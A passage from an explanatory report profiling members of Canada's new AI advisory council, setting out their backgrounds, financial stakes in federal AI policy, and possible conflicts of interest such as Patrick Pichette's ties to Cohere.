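The finance department is also looking for ways to encourage Canadians to reinvest their gains from technology companies in Canadian AI start-ups. A tax break for doing so would bring more money to young companies and might raise their share prices. Radical would benefit as an owner, although it would pay more for its next investments.

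### Graham and the Canada Pension Plan's money

Graham's organisation, CPP Investments, is far larger than Radical. It managed C$863.6 billion at the end of June 2026 (Chouiekh, 2026) for more than 22 million contributors and beneficiaries. It operates "at arm's length from governments" (CPP Investments, 2026), so ministers cannot tell it what to buy.

It is also one of Radical's oldest limited partners. Its known commitments are:

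| Radical fund | Size of fund | From CPP Investments |
|---|---|---|
| First institutional fund, 2019 | US$325 million | US$50 million |
| Growth fund, 2024 | Almost US$800 million | US$75 million |
| Early-stage fund, 2025 | US$650 million | US$75 million |
| Breakouts Fund, 2026 | More than US$1 billion so far | Not published |

BetaKit's *Radical Ventures holds $650-million USD final close for new early-stage AI fund* put CPP Investments' total commitments since 2019 at US$280 million. That is US$80 million more than the three sums in the table combined, and Hemmadi's earlier total shows that CPP Investments committed nearly all of the difference before the 2024 growth fund. Its commitment to the Breakouts Fund is in addition to the US$280 million.

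US$280 million is less than 0.05% of CPP Investments' assets, so few pensioners would notice even if the investments tripled in value. But CPP Investments' money has made up about 9% to 15% of each of Radical's three earlier funds. Jacobs told CPP Investments that its support "immediately opened doors" with other investors.

The relationship therefore matters far more to Jacobs than to Graham. Jacobs will want CPP Investments in his next fund too, so he has a reason not to quarrel with its chief executive in front of the prime minister.

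Another public investor, PSP Investments, has backed Radical from the start. It is a federal Crown corporation that invests the pensions of federal public servants, the armed forces and the national police. PSP Investments (2019) named itself among the main limited partners in the 2019 fund, along with CPP Investments, TD Bank and the Weston family's holding company, Wittington. It has also invested in the Breakouts Fund, but the sum does not appear to be public. Because PSP invests to pay pensions, its money differs from a subsidy, but a federally owned body still gains when Radical does.

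CPP Investments has much more at stake in data centres and in the stock market. According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *CPP Investments shifts strategy benchmarks as assets hit $714.4bn in fiscal 2025*, it signed a US$15 billion joint venture that fiscal year with Equinix, a data centre company, and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. The partners are building large data centres in the United States, and the US$15 billion covers the whole project, not just CPP Investments' share. In the spring of 2026, CPP Investments committed US$150 million to support CoreWeave, the company that was to supply Cohere's computing power.

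AI-related shares also helped CPP Investments achieve its best quarter in more than a decade, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *CPP fund hits $863.6 billion on strongest quarter in over a decade*. Graham warned against reading much into one quarter's results. Still, a long AI slowdown like the one Bengio wants would probably reduce the value of many of these holdings at once.

Graham, however, has a stronger interest in safety than a venture investor does. A venture firm can lose a whole start-up and make up for it with another. CPP Investments has to help pay pensions for decades and owns parts of many companies, so an AI accident that damaged the banking system or the power grid would hurt it even if its AI shares had done well. Graham is also an employee, and the profits belong to the pension plan. He earned C$7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Pension Pulse's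 *A Discussion With CPP Investments' CEO on Their Fiscal Year 2026 Results* (2026).

#### Investing at home

The federal decision that would affect Graham most is whether to push pension funds to invest more in Canada. In 2024 the government asked Stephen Poloz, a former Bank of Canada governor, to look for ways to encourage this. CPP Investments had about C$114 billion in Canada in 2025, or roughly 16% of its assets. That is already a large share for a global investor, since Canada is a small part of the world economy. Supporters of more domestic investment argue that Canadians' savings should help build Canadian companies.

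Graham has defended the present approach, saying in May 2026 that each investment department at CPP Investments has had staff dedicated to Canada for some time. That year the organisation committed $750 million to mid-sized Canadian companies through the investment firm Northleaf, according to Wealth Professional's *CPP Investments crosses $793 billion as fund weathers geopolitical storm*. Graham does not appear to have urged any particular federal policy on AI or data centres.

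Ottawa could not easily force the issue, because changing the law that governs CPP Investments requires the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces, with two-thirds of the population of all the provinces. Making Canadian projects more attractive would be simpler. A pension fund wants steady income over many years, and a data centre provides that if a reliable customer promises to rent it for 15 or 20 years. The federal government could be that customer. Graham can tell Carney what length of contract would persuade a pension fund to invest in sovereign AI infrastructure, and his own organisation might then be among the bidders.

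### Agrawal on cheap prediction and moonshots

Agrawal is better known for his ideas than for his investments. He is a professor of strategic management at the University of Toronto and wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018) with two other economists there, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. They define prediction as using information you have to produce information you lack, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or what a blurry scan shows.

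When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, often in places where it wasn't worth the money before. A factory might have 1,000 machines, and 20 of them will break down next month at a cost of $10,000 each. An engineer could find those 20 by inspecting every machine at $300 each, and fixing them early would cost $1,000 each. But the inspections alone would cost $300,000, more than the $200,000 the factory would lose by doing nothing. If software can make the same predictions for $5 a machine, the predictions and early repairs together cost $25,000, and the factory saves $175,000 a month.

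Cheaper prediction also makes other things more valuable, especially data and human judgment. For example, software could estimate each machine's probability of failure, but a manager would still have to decide whether a 30% risk justifies stopping production. This account is most convincing for systems that classify or forecast. It explains less about AI agents, which can make a long series of choices with little human judgment.

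In a later book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), the same three economists tried to explain why the benefits of AI were slow to arrive. They compared AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but productivity rose much more once they redesigned their factories around electricity. On this view, adding AI to one task will bring a company a modest gain, and the large gains will come from changing whole systems.

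This helps explain what Agrawal proposed as a member of the AI Strategy Task Force. ISED assigned him and Patrick Pichette, who was then also an investor, to the theme of scaling Canadian champions and attracting investment. According to *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Riehl, 2026), Agrawal suggested moonshots, ambitious AI projects that would drive the creation of wider infrastructure. A hypothetical project to give every Canadian a quick and reliable diagnosis, for instance, would require shared health records, computing power and new rules for doctors, all of which other projects could later use. This example shows why someone who believes in redesigning whole systems would prefer one huge project to hundreds of small grants.

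Moonshots are also easy to get wrong. The government has to choose a goal that is difficult but achievable, and once it has spent a few billion dollars, it will find it hard to stop. A large project needs large suppliers, so it tends to favour companies that already have investors and political connections in Ottawa. Agrawal's proposal could benefit both Canada and those companies, and his own firm may own shares in some of them.

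#### Intrepid's public investors

That firm is Intrepid Growth Partners, which Agrawal founded in 2023 with Mark Machin and Mark Shulgan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Intrepid Growth Partners closes $525m AI fund backed by state money* that its first fund closed at US$525 million in September 2026. At the time, it owned shares in nine companies, including StackAdapt, an advertising technology company in Toronto, and PhysicsX, a London company that uses AI in engineering.

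More than 80 limited partners contributed, and Stanciuc named five with links to governments. Two are federal Crown corporations: the Business Development Bank of Canada, which lends to and invests in Canadian businesses, and Export Development Canada, which finances exporters. The others are from Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Britain. The amounts the two Canadian bodies committed do not appear to be public. CPP Investments, which Machin used to run, is not among the five.

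Through two Crown corporations, the federal government is already a limited partner in a fund that Agrawal co-founded. If Intrepid's companies do well, Ottawa and Agrawal both make money. He will presumably want both corporations to invest in a second fund one day, and he now advises the government that owns them. AI minister Evan Solomon welcomed the first fund as a way to turn Canadian research into global companies.

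Agrawal also has a stake in federal support through the Creative Destruction Lab, the start-up program he founded at the University of Toronto in 2012. The lab matches founders with experienced entrepreneurs and investors, who set them goals every couple of months, and takes no shares in their companies. In 2018 the federal government gave it C$25 million. Jacobs and his co-founders helped build the lab, according to CPP Investments, so he and Agrawal have known the same circle of founders and investors for years.

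### Vachon, the banker

Vachon ran the Montreal-based National Bank of Canada from 2007 to 2021. He then became an operating partner at J.C. Flowers, an American private equity firm that specialises in financial companies, and in 2022 he joined the board of BCE, Bell's parent company. He seems to have said much less in public about AI policy than Jacobs or Agrawal.

If Vachon is still a director of BCE, that seat matters more than his career in banking. Bell announced a network of AI data centres in British Columbia in 2025 and agreed the same year to sell Cohere's systems to businesses and governments. A federal decision to buy computing power only from Canadian-owned companies would help Bell against American cloud providers. As a director, Vachon would have a legal duty to act in BCE's interests, which is a stronger tie than owning shares.

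His experience could still balance that of the venture investors. A bank that lends a company $10 million gets back at most that amount plus interest, however successful the company becomes, and can lose nearly all of it if the company fails. Bankers therefore spend much of their time asking what could go wrong. That habit is useful when a government considers lending for a data centre, whose chips may be out of date before the loan is repaid.

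### Whether investors should advise on AI policy

The best argument for having investors on the council is that Ottawa has decided to invest. A C$500 million fund is small compared with what leading AI companies raise, and it will achieve little unless private investors add much more. Officials need to know at what stage Canadian companies run short of money, and why some move to the United States even when they can raise enough at home. Jacobs has watched companies make that choice. Graham knows why a pension fund turns projects down, and without his advice the government might learn those reasons only after announcing a project.

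Investors may also be better than officials at judging companies, or at least lose more when they are wrong. Radical backed Cohere years before ChatGPT made language models famous. One success does not prove much, since venture firms mostly talk about their winners, but the experience is relevant to a government that wants to choose national champions.

Critics had already complained about business influence on the AI Strategy Task Force, of which Agrawal was a member. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called its membership "skewed towards industry voices" and the adoption of AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts say Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025). She wanted more attention to the risks for culture, the environment and workers. The council gives Agrawal more direct access to the prime minister than the task force did.

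Jacobs and Agrawal have a financial interest in subsidies, because public support for AI companies would make their funds more valuable. That is true even if they sincerely believe such support is good for Canada. They also did not need seats on the council to be heard. Radical announced its fund at the prime minister's summit, and a federal minister helped to publicise Intrepid's.

Their interest in light rules is less certain. Safety tests that cost $1 million a year would be a heavy burden for a start-up with 20 employees and a trivial one for Google. However, Hadfield's proposed registry would cover only large models, so it would affect Cohere and perhaps Discovery Loop, but not most of the companies in the two portfolios. Her regulatory markets could even create business for venture capital, because the private regulators would be young technology companies that need money.

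A slowdown at the frontier is a different matter. It would hurt Radical directly, and no clever design of the rules would change that.

Carney could reduce the problem by being selective about what he asks them. All four can help him understand how much money a growing AI company needs and what makes investors hesitate. They are much less suited to advising on which companies should receive public money, or whether it should come as a grant. If Jacobs recommended that Ottawa always take shares in return for its support, at a price that protected taxpayers, his advice would deserve particular attention, because Radical would probably do better under grants.

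## The institute and company leaders: Valérie Pisano, Sanja Fidler, Michelle Zatlyn and Eric Lamarre

Four more members have made their careers in organisations that turn AI research into products or help others use those products. Valérie Pisano runs the research institute Mila but is not an AI researcher. Sanja Fidler is a computer science professor who also runs a start-up. Michelle Zatlyn helped build a large internet company, and Eric Lamarre advises big companies on technology.

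None of these four members can be classed simply as a researcher or an investor. Pisano's institute, Mila, is a non-profit, but it is helping to launch a venture fund. Fidler's university research and her company's work concern the same technology. Zatlyn and Lamarre are neither researchers nor professional investors, but federal decisions on data centres, copyright and AI adoption could bring their firms business.

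### Pisano and Mila's federal money

Pisano trained as an economist and was chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil. In 2018 she took over Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Hugo Larochelle leads its science. Pisano is responsible for its budget, staff and partnerships, so she can tell Carney what it costs to keep AI researchers in Canada. Talent and research are on the government's longer list of topics for the council.

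Ottawa supports three national AI institutes: Mila, Toronto's Vector Institute and Edmonton's Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). The federal AI strategy, AI for All, promised more than $200 million to the three institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). Some of the money comes with specific tasks. Amii is running a program to teach Canadians about AI, and Mila leads the strategy's work on open-source AI (McLauchlan, 2026, *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*).

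| Commitment in 2026 | From | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 more research appointments | Ottawa | Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a program that funds leading researchers |
| $130 million | Ottawa | Turning AI research into companies |
| $50 million | Ottawa | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| $13 million | Ottawa | National AI literacy program, run by Amii |
| "Tens of millions", under negotiation in September | Ottawa | Open-source AI, led by Mila |
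| $36 million | Québec | Mila's research |

The open-source funding matters most to Pisano. AI minister Evan Solomon mentioned it at the ALL IN conference on 17 September but would not give a final amount. Pisano confirmed to BetaKit that talks were under way, and Carney named her to the council 15 days later. The final amount does not appear to be public, so she may have started advising the prime minister while still negotiating with his government.

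Mila also launched the Venture Scientist Fund for start-ups that grow out of the three institutes. It did so with Inovia Capital, an investment firm where fellow council member Patrick Pichette used to be a partner. The goal is to raise US$100 million for at least 55 companies, or about US$1.8 million each. Pisano told McLauchlan that Mila wants to keep talent in Canada and produce innovations with social and economic effects. Public money for AI research would help with both and give the fund more companies to choose from.

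### What Mila is building with Mozilla

People can usually download, change and run an open-source AI model for free, but running one reliably inside a company is much harder. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that 79% of developers who add AI to their products use open models, but only 53% of teams ever put a system into regular use. The percentages count different things, and Mozilla has a stake in the result. Still, cost and security are plausible obstacles for a small firm without AI engineers.

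Mila and Mozilla are building a free package to reduce that work. One part is a set of published standards, so that a user can replace any component with a better one. The other is a working system that an organisation can install on its own computers, with controls over who may use which data. A manufacturer, for example, could use an AI assistant to search its manuals and old project files without sending them to an outside company. Mozilla provided the first $5 million, and the data centre company Hypertec, which is also working with Bengio's LawZero, added $1 million.

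To save companies money, the package has to reduce the engineering time needed to run their own AI servers, as a rough calculation with invented prices illustrates. Suppose a company with 50 employees pays a commercial provider two cents for each of 2,000 AI requests a day, or $10,000 over 250 working days. It could instead buy a $15,000 server that lasts three years, which works out to $5,000 a year. But if running the server takes a tenth of the time of an engineer who costs $120,000 a year, the total rises to $17,000. If the package cut the engineer's share to a fiftieth, the total would fall to $7,400, which is less than the company pays its provider.

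The project serves two parts of the council's mandate, adoption and sovereign AI infrastructure. It would give an organisation control over its data and computers, though the model might well come from abroad.

Open models also raise a safety problem because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Mila's package adds little to this risk as long as it uses models that are already available. The risk would grow if Ottawa paid for new and more powerful open models, which it could one day do as part of its promise to lead a global effort on open-source AI.

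In March 2023, Pisano and Bengio both signed an open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Pisano told The Guardian that year that no other industry would be allowed to release a product and then wait to see what happened. Her recent public comments are mostly about talent and open-source AI, so it is hard to tell whether she would support a pause today. Still, Bengio may not be the only council member who would suggest slowing down.

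### Fidler and world models

Fidler joined the University of Toronto in 2014 and specialises in computer vision, which enables machines to interpret images. The chipmaker Nvidia hired her in 2018 to start a research lab in Toronto. She was its first employee and built it up to about 80 people, according to *U of T prof Sanja Fidler leaves as Nvidia's VP* (Riehl, 2026). NVIDIA (2025) says the lab studies spatial intelligence, which means teaching AI to understand and create things in three dimensions.

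Sanja Fidler left Nvidia at the end of July 2026 and soon announced Veeda AI, a Toronto company she runs with two former Nvidia colleagues, Huan Ling and Zan Gojcic. They are developing world models, AI systems that predict how a physical scene will change.

Imagine a robot learning to move a cup across a table. The world model starts with images of the scene and a proposed action, such as a push to the left. It then predicts what the scene will look like a moment later:

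P(next scene | scenes so far, action)

The cup might slide, tip over or fall. The model then starts from its own prediction, takes another action as input and predicts again, so the whole task plays out without a real cup. The robot's control program learns from the simulated successes and failures. A world model can also help once the robot is working, by predicting the results of several possible movements before the robot makes one. *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* (Shao, 2026) mentions both training and control as growing uses.

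According to SiliconANGLE's *Sanja Fidler’s world model startup Veeda AI raises $90M in seed funding* (2026), Fidler argues that robots can't learn enough by trial and error in the real world, because mistakes are dangerous and nobody can run thousands of robots as cheaply as thousands of copies of a program. One robot would need 116 days without a break to make a million ten-second attempts, while a computer running 1,000 simulations at once, each at real-world speed, would finish in less than three hours.

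The simulation has to be accurate, though. A robot may learn to exploit a mistake in the model, for instance by using a grip that works only because the simulated cup has too much friction. Small errors also add up. If a model had a 98% chance of predicting each second correctly, it would have only about a 55% chance of getting 30 seconds right. Fidler and Gojcic have both worked on making AI systems represent reality more accurately, according to *Star researcher Sanja Fidler raises over US$90M for world model startup* (Hemmadi, 2026).

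### Veeda's investors and its need for chips

McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Former Nvidia lab leader Sanja Fidler launches Veeda AI* that Veeda had confirmed raising US$90 million (C$124 million). Hemmadi called it one of Canada's three largest seed rounds (a seed round is a new company's first major sale of shares). Khosla Ventures of Silicon Valley and Jordan Jacobs's firm, Radical Ventures, led the round together, and each has a partner on Veeda's board. Veeda issued 60.6 million shares at US$1 each in late July, so about a third of the money must have come from outside that share issue.

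A company like Veeda needs that much partly because video contains far more data than text. A minute of speech is about 150 words, which a language model might process as 200 pieces. A minute of video at 24 images a second has 1,440 images. Even if the system compresses each image to 250 pieces, it must process 360,000 pieces, 1,800 times as many as for the speech. Veeda has advertised for people to manage the clusters of chips that train its models. At a hypothetical rent of US$2.50 per chip per hour, 1,000 chips would cost about US$22 million a year, almost a quarter of everything the company has raised.

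Fidler therefore knows what computing power a young AI company needs and what happens when it can't get enough. Her experience is relevant to the parts of the mandate on national champions and sovereign AI infrastructure, but she would also gain from generous policies on both. Ottawa created a $300 million fund in 2024 to help smaller companies pay for computing power, and a similar program open to Veeda would let it sell fewer shares to raise money.

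Fidler also has an academic interest, because she holds a research chair under the federal AI strategy. She helped found the Vector Institute, which she has said was meant to slow the loss of Canadian talent. Her Nvidia lab kept dozens of researchers in Toronto, but some of the resulting patents belong to an American company. Veeda could keep more of the value in Canada, but it also lists offices in California, Singapore and Zurich, and a foreign buyer could one day buy the company.

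Fidler does not appear to have taken a public position on the wider risks of AI, such as a loss of human control. She argues for simulation partly because a simulated robot can't injure anyone. World models could also help Bengio's guardrail, which would have to predict physical consequences to check a robot's actions. But better world models will make robots more capable, and a robot that learned well in simulation could still behave badly in a situation the simulation left out.

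### Zatlyn and Cloudflare

Zatlyn comes from Prince Albert, Saskatchewan, and founded Cloudflare with Matthew Prince and Lee Holloway in 2009. The company has been listed in New York since 2019, and about a fifth of all websites use its services. Requests to these sites usually go through Cloudflare's network first. The network keeps copies of pages near readers so they load quickly, and it filters out attacks. If criminals told a million hijacked devices to open a hospital's appointment page at once, Cloudflare would try to block them and let patients through.

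Cloudflare also rents out computing power, including for running AI models, and many AI companies are its customers. This complicates its best-known position on AI, that AI companies should ask before copying web content and pay for it if the owner wants.

Website owners used to let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them readers. AI chatbots answer many questions directly, so fewer people click through to the source. In June 2025, Cloudflare calculated that Google's crawler, the program that copies web pages, visited 14 pages for every reader Google sent back. The ratio was about 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic. The AI companies' ratios are probably too high, because some visits from their apps don't show where the reader came from, but the gap is so wide that correcting for this would be unlikely to close it.

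In July 2025, Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also started to test a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for access. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare checks which company it belongs to and whether the owner wants to admit it, block it or charge it. If there is a charge, Cloudflare replies with the price. The crawler can then repeat its request and agree to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the owner. A crawler disguised as an ordinary reader can avoid both the block and the charge unless Cloudflare detects it.

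Several of Canada's largest publishers, including The Globe and Mail and CBC, sued OpenAI in 2024 for using their articles without permission. If Ottawa required AI companies to pay for such use, publishers would need tools to identify and charge crawlers, which Cloudflare sells. If Ottawa allowed free copying, more publishers might pay Cloudflare to block crawlers. Zatlyn's company could therefore gain under either policy, so her advice on copyright may be less predictable than a publisher's or an AI company's.

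#### An American firm and sovereign infrastructure

Her position is more awkward on sovereign AI infrastructure. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, American authorities with a valid order can require a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The Canadian government concluded in a 2020 white paper on cloud services that Canada would not have full sovereignty over its data if the provider was subject to foreign law.

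Storing the data in Canada therefore solves only part of the problem. Encryption can help if only the customer holds the key. But Cloudflare usually has to decrypt web traffic to check it for attacks, so customers of its ordinary service can't rely on that protection. The American government could also forbid US companies from serving a particular foreign customer, although it would have little reason to do so for most Canadian organisations.

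Canadian ownership would not remove every risk either. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file in Cloudflare's bot-detection system disrupted ChatGPT, the social network X and many other services for hours, and a Canadian-owned company could make the same mistake. Zatlyn can explain to Carney how such failures spread, and why a network with data centres in more than 300 cities often withstands attacks better than a smaller domestic one.

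Her company, Cloudflare, has a stake in how Ottawa defines "sovereign". If the definition depends on where the computers are, Cloudflare can compete for federal work by keeping data and processing in Canada, but it can't if the definition depends on who owns the company. Louis Vachon may have the opposite interest, if he is still a director of Bell's parent company. The definition will decide who can bid for many contracts, so hearing from both would help Carney more than hearing from either alone.

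Zatlyn's experience is also relevant to protecting democracy, another part of the mandate. Cloudflare has offered free protection to American state and local election websites since 2017, and to journalists and human rights groups for longer. She does not seem to have taken a public position on catastrophic risks from AI. Her company deals with more familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of data, and she would probably be more useful to the council on those.

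### Lamarre on how companies adopt AI

Lamarre's work fits the government's main goal for AI adoption more closely than any other member's. Under AI for All, the government aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, Hemmadi reported. Lamarre led McKinsey's digital work in North America as a senior partner and is now a special adviser to the firm.

With his colleagues Kate Smaje and Rodney Zemmel, Lamarre wrote *Rewired* (2023), a guide to using digital technology and AI in large companies. They argue that a company should choose an important part of its business and redesign it from start to finish, rather than waste money on scattered experiments. They say it also needs reliable data, its own engineers and a plan to get employees to use the new tools. Their rule of thumb is that a company should expect to spend at least as much on getting people to use a system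 as on developing it.

A bank that takes 20 days to approve a mortgage, for instance, might buy software that reads a customer's pay slips in seconds. If the file then waits a week for an appraiser and another week for a manager, the customer will barely notice the time saved. The bank would gain much more by changing the order of the steps and letting the software approve simple cases. Ajay Agrawal makes a similar argument about the economy as a whole, so Carney will probably hear from two members that adding AI to old ways of working achieves little.

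*The Value of Digital Transformation*, a 2023 Harvard Business Review article by Lamarre and colleagues, compared 20 banks that were ahead in digital technology with 20 that lagged behind. From 2018 to 2022, shareholders in the leading banks earned an average of 8.2% a year, against 4.9% for the others. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that digital technology raises returns, because well-run banks may be better at everything, including technology, and profitable banks have more money to spend on software.

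Lamarre's approach also exposes a weakness in the 60% target, because a company can count as an AI user after making only a small change. To reach the target by 2034, the share of companies using AI would have to rise by about six percentage points a year, which is about the increase Statistics Canada recorded between 2024 and 2025. A government that wanted higher productivity would also have to measure how deeply companies use AI, which is harder and would probably give less flattering results.

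Lamarre's experience also has a gap in small business. About 98% of Canadian businesses with employees have fewer than 100. They can't hire a team of engineers or redesign a whole division, and few could afford McKinsey. A cheap package like the one Mila is building may be more useful to them than the methods in *Rewired*.

The book's chapter on managing risk is mainly about how a company should protect its customers and itself. Lamarre does not appear to have said publicly whether governments should regulate advanced AI or slow it down.

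#### McKinsey's work for Ottawa

Auditor General Karen Hogan reported in June 2024 that 20 federal departments, agencies and Crown corporations had given McKinsey 97 contracts, worth $209 million in total, between January 2011 and February 2023. About 70% of the contracts were awarded without competition.

Hogan found that federal organisations had often disregarded procurement rules and failed to show that they got value for money. This finding mainly criticises the buyers and does not prove that McKinsey's work was poor. The sums are also small for the firm, averaging about $17 million a year, or roughly a thousandth of its worldwide revenue in 2023, although they would matter more to its Canadian offices. No equally thorough count seems to exist for the period since.

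McKinsey could gain more from companies than from the government. If Ottawa subsidised large AI projects in business, some of the money could pay for consultants. A tax credit limited to the wages of a company's own engineers would be less useful to McKinsey, but it would fit the advice in Lamarre's book that companies should employ most of their technical staff themselves. If he gave Ottawa the same advice about its own staff and it followed it, the government would need fewer consultants.

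It is unclear how much any of this affects him personally. Partners share in McKinsey's profits, but a special adviser may not. The government published no list of his clients, investments or board seats when it appointed him, and it has not said whether he worked on any of the 97 contracts.

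## The public officials: Patrick Pichette, Thomas Pitfield and Jody Thomas

The other three members come from government. Patrick Pichette runs a federal agency and can influence which AI systems the government buys. Thomas Pitfield was one of Carney's closest political aides until July 2026 and is a senator, so he can vote on laws about AI. Jody Thomas was national security and intelligence adviser to Carney's predecessor, Justin Trudeau, but no longer holds public office, which leaves the council with only two serving officials.

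### Pichette and Digital Transformation Canada

Carney appointed Pichette on 3 September 2026, a month before launching the council. Pichette's agency is officially called Digital Transformation Canada. According to the Prime Minister's announcement, it combines Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, with the Canadian Digital Service, which develops online services, and parts of other departments. Its job is to supply shared systems, give public servants better tools and use federal purchasing power to help Canadian technology companies grow. Pichette answers to Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for government transformation and procurement.

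Suppose 40 departments each want an AI assistant that answers questions about their internal rules. If each buys its own for $500,000 a year, the government pays $20 million a year. A single shared contract might cost $9 million, and the winner could use it to attract other customers. Pichette's agency can therefore save money and create a national champion with the same contract. But all 40 departments would then depend on one supplier, so a bad choice would do more damage, and the supplier's competitors would lose all 40 customers at once.

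Start-ups have long complained that selling to Ottawa takes too much paperwork and favours large multinationals, according to *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* (Hemmadi, 2026). Earlier programs to fix this achieved little. Carney has recruited prominent outsiders to run several new agencies, but at least one has reportedly struggled. Doug Guzman, a bank executive who took over the Defence Investment Agency, was said to be leaving because the bureaucracy frustrated him.

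Pichette has more experience of large organisations than most venture investors. He was an executive at McKinsey, Sprint Canada and Bell Canada, then chief financial officer of Google from 2008 to 2015. He later chaired Twitter's board. At Inovia Capital he led investments in Cohere, the financial company Wealthsimple and the travel company Hopper. He told a House of Commons committee in November that his federal salary is $1 a year and that he will give a separate stipend to charity, according to *New federal ‘digital transformation’ chief says he took the job for $1* (Morrison, 2026).

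### What Pichette told the AI Strategy Task Force

Pichette was still at Inovia when he wrote his advice to the task force in November 2025. He wanted Canada to announce that it would become the world's lowest-cost provider of safe data centres for countries that want to control their own AI and data, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. "Safe" here probably refers to security and a stable host country rather than AI safety.

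Cheap electricity would help with the cost. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a price cut of one cent per kilowatt-hour saves its owner almost $9 million a year. If the utility is selling below cost, its other customers or taxpayers have to cover the loss. The chips for a centre of that size can cost more than $2 billion, so cheap power alone would not make Canada the cheapest place to build.

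The amount of electricity needed is a bigger obstacle. Pichette proposed adding up to 250 terawatt-hours of annual supply over seven years, according to *Ottawa must help speed up data centre build-out, AI advisors say* (Hemmadi, 2026). That would run about 285 data centres of 100 megawatts each and equals roughly two-fifths of Canada's current generation. In February 2026, Alberta and British Columbia were already restricting new connections for data centres (Hemmadi, 2026). Provinces regulate most utilities, so neither Pichette nor Carney could carry out this plan without provincial cooperation.

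Foreign customers would also have to trust Canadian law. A European government that stored its records in Canada could worry about Canadian courts, just as Ottawa worries about American access to its data, although the European government might consider the risk smaller.

Pichette's advice on pension funds conflicts with that of John Graham, who has defended CPP Investments' current approach to investing in Canada. Pichette proposed that Ottawa make the country's eight largest pension funds each put 1% of their assets into a new technology fund for five years, and eventually 5% into national technology priorities. For CPP Investments, 1% is about $8.6 billion, more than the target for Radical's new fund. Six of the eight funds operate under provincial law, so a federal order would be hard to impose. Venture firms such as Inovia could have gained from the extra money.

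In his most specific proposal, Pichette urged Ottawa to declare Cohere the "national LLM champion" (large language model) and give it contracts worth more than $1 billion each in the public service and defence. Hemmadi (2026) pointed out in *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* that Inovia was a major investor in Cohere. Pichette also sat on Cohere's board from 2025 until September 2026.

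In October 2026 Ottawa announced it would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, as part of a planned $7 billion financing that valued the company at $35.7 billion. The investment does not prove that Pichette's advice persuaded anyone, because several other task force members also wanted national champions and AI minister Evan Solomon had already promised to support them.

Conservative members of Parliament questioned Pichette about this on 19 November. He said he had left Cohere's board and had not been in contact with the company since, according to *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026). He was putting his Inovia investments in a blind trust, where someone else manages them without telling him what they are. His agency's chief operating officer will handle decisions about Cohere. Pichette acknowledged knowing about the investment talks between Cohere and Ottawa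 before he took the job, but said he had no part in Inovia's latest investment. He also said he did not know whether Inovia still owned part of Cohere, although the announcement of the new financing had named Inovia as an investor.

Pichette cannot carry out his largest proposals himself. He could have influenced federal contracts for Cohere, but he has promised to stay out of them. He has more freedom to act on his general procurement advice, which was to favour technology built in Canada and let an AI-focused department make decisions faster with less paperwork.

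### Pitfield and the Prime Minister's Office

Pitfield was Carney's principal secretary, a senior political adviser in the Prime Minister's Office. The chief of staff now ranks higher, although The Canadian Press' *Carney names former UN ambassador Blanchard as chief of staff* (2025) calls principal secretary the top position for a political aide. According to the encyclopedia article *Chief of Staff to the Prime Minister (Canada)*, the highest-ranking aide held the title of principal secretary in the two decades before 1987. Scott Reid, a former communications director to Prime Minister Paul Martin, said Pitfield and the chief of staff were the two people who ran Carney's office.

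As principal secretary, Pitfield advised Carney on AI and the digital economy, among other priorities, according to CP24's *PM Carney poaches Conservative MP in latest batch of Senate appointments* (2026). In 2025, Carney appointed former justice minister David Lametti to succeed him, but seven weeks later both men were working as principal secretaries and Pitfield had no departure date, according to The Hill Times' *Pitfield still in principal secretary post*. Pitfield still held the post when Carney released AI for All in June 2026, so he probably helped shape the strategy on which the council now advises.

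Carney announced Pitfield's appointment to the Senate, the unelected upper house of Parliament, on 7 July 2026. Scott Gilmore, who had been Carney's adviser on foreign policy and defence, was due to replace Pitfield on 22 July, according to CFJC Today's *Carney shuffles PMO as aide leaves to run in B.C. byelection* (2026). Senators examine and amend bills and investigate national issues. They can serve until age 75, and a prime minister who dislikes their opinions cannot dismiss them.

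The appointment was controversial partly because Carney changed the rules on the same day. Trudeau had set up an independent board to recommend candidates and required that candidates be non-partisan. Carney dropped that requirement, arguing that people with political experience would make the Senate more effective (Prime Minister of Canada). *Carney defends appointment of his principal secretary to Senate* (Duggan, 2026) reports that his office confirmed he chose Pitfield himself. Carney said the Senate needed Pitfield's strong knowledge of technology. Lori Turnbull, a political scientist at Dalhousie University, expected Pitfield to become Carney's "right hand" in the Senate.

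Pitfield's Liberal ties also long predate Carney's government. His father was the country's top public servant under Pierre Trudeau, who then made the elder Pitfield a senator. Thomas Pitfield was a childhood friend of Justin Trudeau and is married to the Liberal MP Anna Gainey. *The most cynical Senate appointments* (Smith, 2026) mentions these connections and puts "independent" in quotation marks when describing how Pitfield will sit in the Senate. Carney appointed a Conservative MP, Richard Martel, at the same time, so party loyalty alone does not explain his choices.

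#### Campaign data

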